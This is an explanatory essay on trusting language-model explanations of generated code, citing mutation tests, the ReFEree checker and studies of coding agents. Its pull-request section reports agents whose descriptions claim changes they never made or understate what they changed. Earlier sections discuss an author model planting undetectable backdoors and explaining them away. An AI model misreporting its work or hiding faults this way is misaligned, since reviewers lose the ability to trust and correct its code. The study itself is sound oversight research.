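# Relying on a language model to explain a generated program

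## What reading a generated program was meant to give, and the objection

A generated program is source code that a language model, or an automatic search procedure, has written to do a task in place of the model. At least in principle, a programmer can read the code, run parts of it and work out what it does without trusting whoever wrote it. This property, called inspectability, is one reason to have a model write a program for a task it could have done directly, because the model itself is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do with an input that nobody has tried.

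Many programs are too long for anyone to read, which limits their inspectability. A person can ask a language model what such a program does, but someone who wanted a program to avoid relying on a neural network then relies on one for the description. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often such descriptions are right and whether anyone can find out when they are wrong.

### Skalse's proposal

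Joar Skalse argued for generated programs as a safety measure in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a short forum post of 2 July 2023 that he introduced as a bit of a thought dump. Skalse has a doctorate in computer science from Oxford and was a member of the Future of Humanity Institute before it shut down.

He starts from problems whose solutions people can check without trusting the source. A mathematical proof is the standard example, since a reader who follows every step doesn't have to trust the mathematician. To accept that a chess move is good, however, one must either be good at chess or trust the player's skill and willingness to give good advice. Much of what people want from AI resembles the chess move, because in engineering, business or politics it is hard to tell whether an output is correct. Automation is also much less useful if someone must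 check everything.

Skalse lists three ways to get assurance about an AI system's output. People can check the output by hand. They can come to trust the network through interpretability research, formal verification or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). They can also come to trust the training process that produced the network. He adds a fourth way, in which the network writes a program that people can interpret, and the program produces the output. In chess, for example, the program picks the move. A person who understands the program can then accept the move without being able to judge the move itself and without having any view about the network.

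His worked example is medical advice. A developer who fine-tunes a language model and red-teams it can be reasonably sure that it won't recommend homeopathy. But being very sure is difficult, because nobody can try every input or understand what all the arrays of numbers inside the network are doing. If the model instead writes an expert system, a program of explicit rules that lead from symptoms and findings to advice, the developer might be able to establish that no input leads to a recommendation of homeopathy.

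Skalse does not spell out how that demonstration would go, but it could work as follows. Suppose the program can only output treatments that appear in the conclusions of its rules. The developer lists all the conclusions. If the list contains no homeopathic remedy, no combination of inputs can produce one, however the rules' conditions interact. Testing on sample patients could not show this, because tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of. The demonstration requires someone to recognise a homeopathic remedy under whatever name the rule gives it, and it requires the advice to come from the rules. It would not work for a program that assembles its advice from fragments or fetches it from an outside database.

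### The replies, and a concession

The first commenter on the post objected that writing an interpretable program with general intelligence is probably much harder than building a neural network with it. The commenter said that every known example of intelligent behaviour comes from a large, messy, optimised system, either a brain or a neural network, and none from an expert system. Skalse replied that if the workings of intelligence are fundamentally uninterpretable, attempts to interpret neural networks must fail too, but if strong interpretability is possible, interpretable programs exist for every important task. He left it as an empirical question whether a language model could write them.

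The conditional is reasonable, but it concerns only whether such programs exist. A program can be a million lines long even if each part is understandable.

A second commenter doubted that rule-based programs would be robust. Interesting tasks have many edge cases, and ad-hoc rules would probably fail on them more often than a small network trained for the job. Transparency would then help people understand the failures after they had happened. Skalse had no counterexample. He thought the main trouble with older symbolic systems was the labour they took. IBM's question-answering system Watson, for example, needed a large team of experts for four years. He suggested that a fleet of language models could spend 1,000 subjective years on a program over a weekend. That would remove the labour problem but create another, because people could not read that much engineering work in a few days.

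A later commenter defended the scheme by arguing that explaining a neural network is at least as hard as writing and explaining a program that does the same task about as well. Anyone who can explain the network can hand it over as the program, together with the explanation, and the freedom to choose a different program ought to make the job easier. The commenter expected realistic programs to be mixed, such as a chess engine with an ordinary search procedure and a small network that evaluates positions. In this version, the model delivers the explanation along with the program, which raises the question of who checks the explanation.

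In the most consequential exchange, a commenter asked how anyone could first check that the network writing the program is safe, if that network is itself uninterpretable. Skalse replied that in theory nobody needs to, for the same reason that nobody needs to trust the mathematician. He conceded that in practice the network must be "reasonably aligned". Its developers must at least be able to get it to write code without inserting trojans or backdoors (code that does harm when some secret condition holds) that they cannot detect. He expected this to be much easier than aligning an autonomous agent, because writing software is a short-sighted task that requires no lasting goals.

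How much that concession weakens the scheme depends on how many faults the reader can detect. For a program of fifty lines it matters very little, because a competent reader will find most of them. If nobody reads the program, every fault goes undetected, so the condition requires that the author put in no faults at all. Relying on that means trusting the author, which the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

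### Length, and the texts people read instead

When a program is short enough to read whole, a reader can see its rules and judge them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), an essay by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, prints a short program that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release. An algorithm called CORELS learned the program from data. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts none. On data from Broward County, Florida, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and that takes in more than 130 factors. Anyone can see that the rules don't use race. It also takes only a few seconds to notice that they predict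 the arrest of every 19-year-old man, including those with a clean record, which some readers will find objectionable.

The format alone does not guarantee this. Rudin points out that careless methods for learning rules may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate, and she cites the old finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Practical software far exceeds both numbers.

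The quantity of generated code is also growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, by the company's own count, Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. Fortune (2026) gave lower figures elsewhere, such as about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025 and about 29% of American Python functions on GitHub. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads every proposed change there before it merges. This check is useful, but the company's retrospective analysis found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

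An explainer is a language model that describes a program to a person, whether or not the same model wrote the program. Its explanations come in three forms. A summary describes the whole program. An annotation describes one part of it, and can be a comment beside a line, a docstring (a short description at the head of a function of what it does), or a description of a change. An answer responds to a reader's question. Suppose Skalse's medical program has grown to 40,000 rules. The summary might describe it as recommending treatments in line with national guidelines. An annotation on one block of rules might be "adjusts doses for kidney disease". If a reader asked whether the program ever recommends homeopathy, the answer might be no.

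People have good reasons for wanting such texts. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, an anonymous position paper, lists a natural-language interface as the first new opportunity and interactive explanation as the second. It cites interviews in which physicians and policymakers strongly preferred explanations in the form of a dialogue. The first danger it lists is hallucinated explanations, which are fluent statements with no basis in the thing they describe.

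An explanation is faithful if its statements are true of what the program does when it runs. A faithful explanation can still mislead a reader by leaving out behaviour. If one of the 40,000 rules recommends a homeopathic remedy for insomnia, the summary about national guidelines is false, but the annotation about kidney disease is still true, and so may be 10,000 other annotations. A reader who sees only those annotations will be misled. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because there is no sentence to check.

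### The objection in steps

The case against relying on an explainer runs as follows.

1. The point of a generated program was that inspection would replace trust in its author.
2. The program is too long for the reader to read.
3. The reader therefore reads the explainer's text instead.
4. The explainer is itself an opaque neural network, and nobody has verified its text.
5. So the reader's trust has moved from the author to the explainer. It has not gone.

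When the same model writes and explains a program, a reader who relies on the explanation is still trusting that model's description of its own work.

### What Rudin's argument proves about programs

An argument in Rudin's essay seems to settle the matter in favour of the objection. She writes about models that make predictions in courts and hospitals, and about the habit of "explaining" such a model by building a second, simpler model to imitate it. She defines a black box as a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. A program of half a million lines fits the second description, even though every line is visible.

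Rudin writes that explanations of a model must be wrong. An explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the model any more. A simpler explanation must depart from the model somewhere, and the reader does not know where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. They also have to troubleshoot both instead of just the model.

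Rudin's argument has to be modified before it applies to programs. An explanation in Rudin's sense is a model that makes a prediction for every case, so wherever it fails to match what it explains, it predicts something false. An explanation in English can leave cases out. "This program never opens a network connection" can be true without describing the rest of the program. Rudin's argument therefore shows that a short description of a long program must omit something, but not that it must be false.

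Suppose a program contains *k* independent two-way choices, each of which changes what the program does on some input. There are then 2^*k* possible programs, no two of which behave the same on every input. If the explainer can write fewer than 2^*k* different summaries, at least two of these programs must share a summary, and a reader who has only that summary cannot tell which of them is running.

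There are exceptions where a short description is completely faithful to a program's output. "Returns the same numbers in ascending order" completely describes the output of a sorting routine for every possible list, whether the routine has ten lines or a thousand. The routine is still needed, because the sentence can't sort anything. Rudin's step from "completely faithful" to "equal to the original" therefore fails for descriptions that don't run. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must guarantee, written in a language that a machine can check. Short specifications exist for tasks with simple definitions. They are unlikely to exist for a pile of special cases, which is what Skalse's second commenter expected any program for an interesting task to be.

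Rudin's point about not knowing which 10% of explanations are wrong applies unchanged to annotated programs. If a program has 1,000 annotations and 99% of them are true, ten are false, and nothing on the page shows which ones.

She also warns that an explanation can match a model's outputs but misdescribe how it produces them. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin holds that this inference was unsound because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. A summary of a program can mislead in the same way. For example, "flags payments from high-risk countries" may fit every case a reader tries, although the program actually checks the currency. COMPAS is a trade secret, so people outside the company had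 to argue from its outputs, whereas someone with a generated program can search its text and find that it never reads the country.

### Explaining a network and explaining a program

Another objection concerns whether a language model has access to the process that produced its output. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) considers a model that is asked to explain something it has produced. The explanation comes from another run of the model, which again predicts one word after another. A real account of how the output came about would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations involved. If the model cannot access these while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they appear to describe.

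The argument holds only if the model has no such access, and experiments are needed to show how far that is true of any particular model. An explanation of what a program does does not depend on whether the model has that access. Sarkar's doubts apply in full to a question about the network, such as "Why did you write the loop this way?" But "What does the loop do with an empty list?" is about a fixed text, and anyone can check the answer by running the loop on one, however the text was produced. Sarkar makes much the same distinction when he writes that, for a system that generates spreadsheet formulas, explaining what the formula does matters far more than explaining how the model produced it.

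People can refute a claim about either a program or a network by running it. For example, one prompt that leads a network to recommend homeopathy refutes the claim that it never does. But programs have two other advantages. First, each construct in a programming language has a defined meaning, so a statement about the mechanism, such as "it drops records older than 90 days before it takes the average", refers to particular lines and is true or false of them. Second, people can sometimes confirm a claim about a program for all inputs at once, as with the list of rule conclusions. Large networks rarely have either advantage, since a claim about their mechanism is a claim about billions of numbers that have no individual meaning.

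The advantage also disappears when a program's text does not determine what it does. A 200-line script that trains a neural network is easy to read, but reading it reveals very little about what the trained network will do. The same is true of a program that sends the hard part of its task to a language model. A reader can inspect only the ordinary parts of the mixed programs discussed under Skalse's post.

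### Which premises hold

The claim that inspection was meant to replace trust is fair to Skalse, but it overstates how much trust inspection can replace. A person who reads every line of a program still trusts the compiler, the hardware, the libraries that the program calls and their own ability to stay attentive. The trusted part is whatever a person must still take on trust after all the checks. No method eliminates it, so it is more useful to compare the trusted parts that different methods leave.

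Whether a program is too long to read depends on the question. Nobody can read 40,000 rules with understanding, but a short script can list their conclusions, so the demonstration about homeopathy works about as well for 40,000 rules as for forty. Rudin notes that a logical model may be large as a whole and still give a small explanation for each decision. If four rules produced the advice for one patient, a doctor can read those four. Some questions have no such shortcut. For example, whether the program doses correctly for every child with kidney disease depends on how hundreds of rules combine, and the objection holds there.

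One could also refuse to use the long program. Rudin would advise this, since her essay asks people to build models they can understand instead of explaining opaque ones. She has found that high-stakes prediction from structured data rarely needs a complicated model. But her evidence comes from risk scores and power-grid failures, and it does not show that payroll software or a compiler could be reduced to a page. For the medical program, her advice is worth trying first.

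Readers can also use an explanation to find the code they need to read, rather than as a substitute for the program. A reader who learns from a summary that doses are set in three functions can open those three and skip the rest. A false statement then does less damage, because the reader sees that the code does something else. This doesn't help with omissions, because the reader has no reason to open a function that the summary leaves out.

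The objection's weakest step is to treat the explainer's text as unverified because the explainer is opaque. Skalse's comparison with the mathematician also applies to the explainer, since an opaque source can produce a statement that people are able to check. For example, people can check "The program never recommends homeopathy" against the list of conclusions, whatever network wrote the sentence. A checkable claim is one that a test, an automatic analysis of the code or a proof can confirm or refute without anyone having to believe the explainer. The explainer's opacity does not matter much if the explanation consists of such claims and somebody checks them, but the objection still holds for explanations made up of phrases like "handles errors gracefully".

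That argument depends heavily on somebody checking the claims. Sarkar recounts how New York lawyers filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. They tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in two legal databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis. The reply was easy to check, since a search of either database would have refuted it, but the lawyers relied on it anyway. A reader who asks the explainer whether its summary is accurate is doing the same thing.

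### Where the trust can end up

The objection therefore holds for some explanations but not others, and we need evidence to tell which. There are three possible outcomes.

The reader may have only shifted all their trust from the program's author to the explainer. In that case they have no better reason to believe the explanation than they had to believe the author, and being able to read the program has not helped them. This is likely if explainers tend to go wrong on exactly the programs that contain a fault, or if readers accept explanations without opening the code.

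The explanation may instead reduce how much the reader has to take on trust. Let *p* be the probability that a program contains a harmful fault, and *q* the probability that the explanation fails to reveal the fault when there is one. A reader who relies on the explanation alone misses a harmful fault with probability *p* × *q*. If *p* is 5% and *q* is 40% (numbers chosen only for illustration), the risk falls from 5% to 2%. If *q* is 100%, the risk stays at 5%.

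The figure that matters, *q*, differs from the explainer's general error rate. Across all programs, 95% of an explainer's statements could be true and *q* could still be close to 100%, if its errors are concentrated where a program departs from what its names and layout suggest. In experiments with deliberately altered programs, summaries do lean towards what the code appears to be meant to do. A second model might lower *q* if it does not make the same mistakes. If the program's author planted the fault and also writes the explanation, there is no reason to expect *q* to be low.

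Finally, a developer may still have to trust a language model's explanation for some questions but not for others. For the question about homeopathy in the medical program, the developer relies on the script that listed the conclusions, the fact that all advice comes from the rules, and whoever recognised the remedies on the list, rather than on a language model's description. For the quality of the advice as a whole, the same developer may have nothing better than the summary. Checks like the one for homeopathy settle only the questions that someone asks, and the explainer still has some influence over which questions those are, because a reader who has seen only the summary will use it to decide what to ask.

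## Testing whether a summary follows what the program does

A reader who relies on a summary needs to know how often it would fail to reveal a fault in the program. One can test this by putting a known fault into a program and seeing whether the summary changes. Reading the summary alone is not enough, because a description of what the code was meant to do looks just as convincing as a description of what it does. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, built a test on the idea of planting faults, which they took from software testing, where programmers do this to a correct program to find out whether its tests catch the faults.

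### The mutation test

The test needs a mutant, which is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change in behaviour. It has four steps.

1. Ask a language model to summarise the original program.
2. Change one behaviour of the program to make the mutant.
3. Ask the model to summarise the mutant, with the same prompt but in a fresh session, so that it cannot copy from its first summary.
4. Compare the two summaries. If a person can tell from them what changed, the mutant counts as a hit. If not, it counts as a miss.

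Khatib and colleagues always used the prompt "Explain the following code snippet in plain English". They also set the model to choose its most likely wording each time, so that differences between two summaries would come from the code and not from chance.

The test used three types of change to the program, called mutations. A statement mutation removes, repeats or moves a line. A value mutation changes a constant or a parameter. A decision mutation changes an operator, for example by turning "equals" into "does not equal".

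The change must affect what the program does when it runs. Suppose a loop counts up from 0 in steps of one while the counter is less than 10. Changing the condition to "while the counter is not 10" leaves the loop's behavior the same, so an unchanged summary is correct. The tester can rule out such a change by finding one input on which the original and changed programs give different results.

One of the paper's examples uses a heap, a list arranged so that the smallest item always comes first. A method called get_min returns the first item, or nothing if the heap is empty. The mutant returns the last item instead. On the heap 1, 3, 2, 7, 4, the original returns 1 and the mutant returns 4. GPT-4 summarised both versions as "This method returns the smallest element in the heap". That summary is false for the mutant, but nothing in it would make a reader suspicious, and the method's name seems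 to confirm it. A test could also miss the fault if it used a heap with only one item, where the first item is also the last.

People compared the summaries because automatic similarity measures count shared words, and two summaries can share nearly every word even when one has "greater than" where the other has "less than". Khatib and colleagues also considered generating code from each summary and running it, but they expected errors in the generated code to obscure whether the summary had captured such a small change.

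### GPT-4 on longer and more complicated programs

The first experiment used 12 Python programs, which GPT-4 wrote from the researchers' prompts and the researchers then edited. Three programs were a single function, three were a single class (a bundle of data with the functions that work on it), three were several classes, and three were several classes running in parallel threads. The researchers made 27 mutants of each program, 324 in total, with changes at the beginning, middle and end of the code. Two of the researchers independently classified every mutant and agreed on 96.6% of them.

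GPT-4's summaries revealed 76.5% of the changes in single functions. The figure fell to 33.3% in single classes, 28.4% in programs with several classes and 17.3% in multithreaded programs. Whether the change came early or late in the code made no detectable difference. The type of change had no significant effect overall, although in single-class programs the summaries revealed 48% of value mutations and 19% of decision mutations.

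The programs behind the hits had a median length of 60 lines, and those behind the misses 116. Length itself may not have caused the misses, because programs with more classes and threads also tend to be longer, and the experiment did not vary length separately. With only three programs in each category, the exact percentages also depend on which programs the researchers happened to use. Neither problem is likely to explain a drop from 76.5% to 17.3%. If anything, the programs may have been easy for GPT-4, since it wrote most of the code.

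Program length also matters when a model judges whether a program satisfies a stated property. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), the base model detected 80.8% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines but only 30.4% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Its accuracy on programs that did satisfy the property stayed roughly level, so it became more inclined to answer that the property held as programs got longer. Extra training on records of bugs, combined with reasoning before the answer, raised the two detection rates to 91.7% and 57.1%, but detection still declined with length.

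### Human-written programs and GPT-5.2

The version of GPT-4 in these experiments dates from November 2023, so its scores are out of date. Khatib and colleagues also had both GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.2 summarize a second set of mutants. They took 50 programs from Less Basic Python Problems, a collection that people with competitive programming experience wrote from scratch or from non-public sources so that models would not have seen the solutions in training. They made one mutation of each type to each program, which gave 150 mutants. The table shows the share of changes that the summaries revealed.

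| Type of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
| Decision | 44% | 88% |
| Value | 58% | 92% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-5.2 is clearly better, but its summaries still missed 22 of the 150 changes (about 15%). Twelve of the 22 were statement mutations, which were the hardest to catch, possibly because removing or repeating a line leaves no odd-looking constant or operator. If the 150 mutants were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a miss rate of about 10% to 21%. One researcher classified all of them, which matters little for the comparison between the models but adds some doubt about the absolute figures.

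Most of these programs are single functions, the easiest category for GPT-4 in the first experiment. Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on the 12 synthetic programs, so this test provides no GPT-5.2 figure for programs long enough to make people want a summary. They expect GPT-5.2 to do worse on complicated code than on short functions, though probably not as badly as GPT-4.

People also miss changes. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 35 participants tried to find mutations by reading code. On average, they found 88.5% of the mutations in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They spent about two minutes on their own code and four on unseen code. Reading unfamiliar code is therefore also an imperfect check, even when the reader knows that something is wrong.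 The figures don't show whether people do better than models, because the participants knew they were looking for mutations, whereas the models were only asked to explain the code.

### Two ways to miss a change

The misses came about in two ways, and they mislead a reader differently.

Some summaries were too general to mention the changed behaviour. In a program that connects a set of points with the lowest total weight, a function follows a chain of links until it reaches an item that is its own parent, then returns that item. The mutant reached the right item but returned nothing, which would break the code that called it. GPT-4's summaries accurately described how both versions find the item, but neither mentioned a return value, so the summary of the mutant missed the fault.

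Other summaries described the textbook algorithm instead of the code. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, moves a counter through each half of a list. When the researchers deleted the line that advanced one counter, the summary still described it as advancing. In another program, a table was supposed to grow when the number of stored items divided by its capacity exceeded 0.7. The mutant multiplied the two numbers, but the summary still used the words "divided by". GPT-4 seems to have recognised a familiar routine and filled in its usual steps.

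The text a program prints can mislead a model in the same way. One function listed customers and their wallet balances. The mutant printed the contents of their shopping carts instead but kept the label "Wallet:", and the summary still reported wallet balances. Misleading comments and names can have a similar effect.

A more detailed summary may fill in an omission, but it may still describe the textbook algorithm instead of the program. The merge sort summary was already detailed enough to mention the counter, and more detail from the same model could have added more false statements about standard steps. A reader can at least tell that a vague summary doesn't specify the return value, whereas the false sentence about the counter gives them no reason to look at the code.

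### What hits and misses measure

The mutation test measures whether a summary reflects a change to the program, not how much of the summary is true. If GPT-5.2 made the same false claim about both versions but reported the changed constant, the mutant would still count as a hit.

The test also counts a true but general summary as a miss. This is fair if the reader wants to use the summary to find faults, but less fair if the reader only wants a rough idea of what each part of the program is for. A summary that revealed every change to a long program would have to describe nearly every line, and few people would want to read it. The miss rate therefore includes both false statements and omissions that may be reasonable, and the published totals do not separate them.

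A summary can also score a hit more easily than it can usefully warn a reader. The person scoring the test has both summaries, but an ordinary reader has only the summary of the program as it stands. One mutant of merge sort split only lists with more than two items, instead of more than one. GPT-4 correctly reported that the function checked for a length greater than 2. This counted as a hit, but a reader would notice the fault only if they knew that the number should be 1.

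In just over 48% of GPT-5.2's hits, the summary removed this difficulty by indicating that something was wrong, with phrases like "will crash", "bug" or "should be". That is roughly 41% of all 150 mutants, which is probably closer to the detection rate that a reader without the original summary could count on, although an alert reader would catch some of the others. Such warnings are also easiest to produce for a standard algorithm that the model has learned. A company's own payroll rule has no textbook version to compare with, so a wrong rate may look as plausible as the right one.

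The miss rate is the most direct estimate available for summaries of *q*, the probability that an explanation fails to reveal a fault, but it will be too low for readers who see only one summary. It also comes from small changes that look accidental, whereas someone planting a backdoor would choose a change that blends in with the surrounding code. The test doesn't measure how often a summary would reveal that kind of change.

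A developer can run the test on the program in question and choose the changes that would matter most, such as changes to a dose limit or a permission check. But a small number of mutants proves little. Even if a summary reveals all of 20 mutants, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the model passes on short functions, the developer should also test it on the longest parts of the program, since the GPT-4 results suggest it will do worst there.

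### Checking a summary sentence by sentence

*ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that tries to identify which sentences of a summary are false, which the mutation test does not do. The tool takes one summary of one piece of code, so it needs no mutant.

First, ReFEree maps the project by recording which functions, classes and variables refer to which others. From this map it fetches the definitions of whatever the code uses directly. A sentence about a function that the code calls may be impossible to judge without that function's own text. Next, ReFEree splits the summary into sentences. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini in the main experiments, then answers four questions about each one:

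- Does it get the name of something wrong?
- Does it get a type wrong, for example by saying that a function returns text when it returns a list?
- Does it misstate what the code does?
- Does it add something irrelevant or something that the code cannot support, such as a claim about where people use the function?

Each check scores 1 if there is no error and 0 if there is one, and the summary's score is the average. A five-sentence summary gets 20 checks, so if it fails three, its score is 17/20, or 0.85.

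The four questions are based on real errors. Three annotators examined 300 summaries, written by three models, of 100 Python and Java functions, and counted an error only when at least two of them reported it. Of the 384 errors they found, 35% misstated the code's behaviour and 33% were irrelevant or unsupported content. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, still made 93 errors in its 100 summaries. All three models are now small and old, so current models would presumably make fewer errors.

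To test ReFEree, the researchers had ChatGPT write 2,055 summaries with at least one deliberate error in each. Language models proposed labels, and three people corrected them. ReFEree's verdict on a sentence matched the final label about 93% of the time. Always giving the more common verdict would have matched about 63% of the time in Python. But if each check were independently right 93% of the time, about 30% of five-sentence summaries would still contain at least one wrong verdict.

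Agreement on the overall quality of a summary was much weaker. People rated each summary from 1 to 5, and their ratings had an average correlation with ReFEree's scores of 0.459 for Python and 0.480 for Java across three standard measures, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best rival method reached 0.400 and 0.406. ReFEree gives a wrong variable name the same weight as a wrong account of what the function does. When the researchers gave names half the weight of behaviour, the Python figure rose only to 0.462, so the equal weighting explains little of the disagreement. The individual verdicts are therefore more useful than the score, since they show a reader which sentences to compare with the code.

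Those verdicts are wrong more often when the code depends on more things defined elsewhere. On the question about behaviour, ReFEree was wrong for 2.6% of sentences when the code had no such dependencies and 10.6% when it had eleven or more. Overall, false alarms about behaviour were about three times as common as missed errors, which is preferable for someone who will read the code anyway.

Bae and colleagues chose not to score completeness. They argue that a false statement can mislead developers however comprehensive the summary is. That is true, but it means ReFEree doesn't penalise omission, so a summary that consists of one true sentence scores a perfect 1. If it worked perfectly, ReFEree would flag the statement that the altered get_min returns the smallest element, but it would pass the summary that left out the missing return value. The mutation test would catch both. It makes sense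 to use the two together, ReFEree to find statements that may be false and mutants to find what the summary leaves out. Using ReFEree still requires trusting the language model that answers the four questions.

### Whole repositories

Several studies from 2026 examine summaries of whole repositories, the collections of files that make up a software project. Khatib and colleagues leave mutation testing at that scale to future work, and these studies all use other measures instead. Most of the summaries come from models released in 2025, so the best current models may do better.

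*Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the Sungkyunkwan University group that built ReFEree, compared several documentation tools on 20 Python repositories. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each statement against the code. It judged that the code supported 81.5% of the statements from DeepWiki, a commercial service that documents repositories, and 84.5% of those in the overview that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code writes. That overview named only 48.8% of the main modules and components expected under the researchers' measure. With the existing tools, an average of 13% of pairs of documents about connected pieces of code contradicted each other.

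The researchers' own system, MemDocAgent, describes each piece of code after the pieces it depends on, stores these descriptions and checks each new one against them. With GPT-5-mini, 98.3% of its statements passed the judge. Many of the false statements therefore do not seem to be an unavoidable result of size. But no human labels support these percentages, and a system that revises its text until it passes one automatic check is likely to do well on another.

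Omissions are harder to eliminate. *Agent4cs* (2026) measured how many of a codebase's important keywords appeared in summaries of the code. Coverage fell as the folders became more deeply nested, while each large model, including GPT-5, kept writing summaries of about the same length.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, tested how much generated documentation helps someone who depends on it. They took features from the histories of 12 well-known Python projects, gave a language model excerpts from generated documentation, and asked it whether the project already contained a given feature. Guessing would be right half the time. The model was right about 65% of the time on average with documentation from the best of four tools, and about 54% with documentation from DeepWiki. When the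 task was to fill in missing technical details of a feature, the model gave exact answers about 28% of the time with the best tool's documentation, compared with 18% without any documentation.

Some of these failures may have been caused by the search that chose the excerpts. The model saw at most 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) of documentation for each question, and the missing sentence may have been in the rest. A person searching a long document has the same problem, so the result is still relevant to how people would use the documentation.

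In the same study, tools that described individual functions did better than those that described only files or modules. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, also found that summaries covered more features when tools built them from descriptions of single methods, although this makes the text longer. Wang and colleagues also warn about asking a model to rate documentation for completeness and usefulness. In one case, a model gave full marks to two sets of documentation, although one supplied all four details a developer needed and the other supplied none. *The Code of Theseus* (2026) uses a much newer model, GPT-6 Luna, to rate documents recovered from 1,000 repositories, but treats the ratings as uncalibrated and uses them only for comparison. Such ratings can help someone choose between models, but they do not measure how many statements in a document are false.

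One way to avoid both omissions and textbook descriptions is to use fixed rules, rather than a language model, for most of the writing. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) translates Python into structured English mostly this way. A rule that turns "divide" into "divided by" and "multiply" into "multiplied by" translates the operation in the code, even if the usual algorithm has a different one. The translation made the wrong behaviour visible for 169 of 203 bugs in programs from Claude Opus 4.7 and 156 of 191 in programs from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of the rest depended on details of Python or its libraries that the English text does not explain.

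Those figures are an upper limit on what readers would find, because the two programmers who judged whether each bug was visible had the failing tests and error messages in front of them. The translation also keeps detail that a summary would leave out, so a long program produces a long text. Yuan and colleagues accept that users will not review all of it line by line, and they have a language model point out lines that look suspicious.

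## Comments and change descriptions written by the program's author

Most generated programs come with some explanation, even if the reader doesn't ask for one. The model that writes the code also writes comments, names functions and variables, and describes each change it makes. These texts can mislead a person who reads them instead of the code. They can also mislead a language model that is later asked to explain the program, because it reads the comments and names along with the code.

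A false comment is easy to overlook because comments don't affect how a program runs. Suppose a comment in the medical program reads "halves the dose for patients with kidney disease", but the code halves it only for adults. A test of a child's dose may reveal the fault in the code, but ordinary tests don't compare the code with the comment.

### Descriptions that do not match the change

Programmers usually review new code as a pull request, a proposed change to a project. It has a title, a description and a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, can write both the code and the description. A reviewer who trusts the description may read the diff less carefully or only in part.

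Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often such descriptions fail to match the change. They took 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in popular public projects on GitHub. That is too many to read, so they computed a score for each one from three signals:

- **Scope:** whether the length of the description fits the amount of code that changed.
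- **File type:** whether the agent changed the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation.
- **Task type:** whether the wording fits the pull request's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature".

The score is 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type, and a higher score means a better match. File type has the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence. Gong and colleagues flagged every pull request that scored below 0.61, the threshold that best matched their own labels on a sample.

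The weights affect which mismatches the score detects. Suppose each signal runs from 0 to 1. If a description mentions new tests but the agent changed no test files, file type might score 0 and the other two signals 1. The total would then be 0.60, just low enough for a flag. If a one-line description of an enormous change scores 0 on scope and 1 on the other two signals, the total is 0.70, and the pull request passes. The score is therefore better at detecting claims about work the agent never did than at detecting omissions.

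It flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. The rate varied about twentyfold between agents.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

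The researchers read 974 pull requests and found at least a partial mismatch between the description and the code changes in 432. In 45.4% of these, the description included changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. These proportions probably overrepresent the kinds of mismatch that the score detects well, since 374 of the 974 pull requests were included only because the score had flagged them.

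The kinds of mismatch also varied with the task. More than half of the mismatches in bug fixes were claims of changes the agent had not made. In refactoring, where a programmer reorganises code without meaning to change its behaviour, the most common problem was understated scope, at 40.5%. Reviewers could easily miss such an omission, because they have little reason to look for a change in behaviour when they expect none.

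### How far to trust the 1.7%

Two of the researchers checked the score by labelling 600 pull requests by hand, including some from every agent, task type and range of scores. They found that 74.2% of the score's flags were correct (its precision) and that it caught 54.8% of the misaligned descriptions (its recall). Those rates correspond to 23 correct flags, 8 false alarms and 19 misses.

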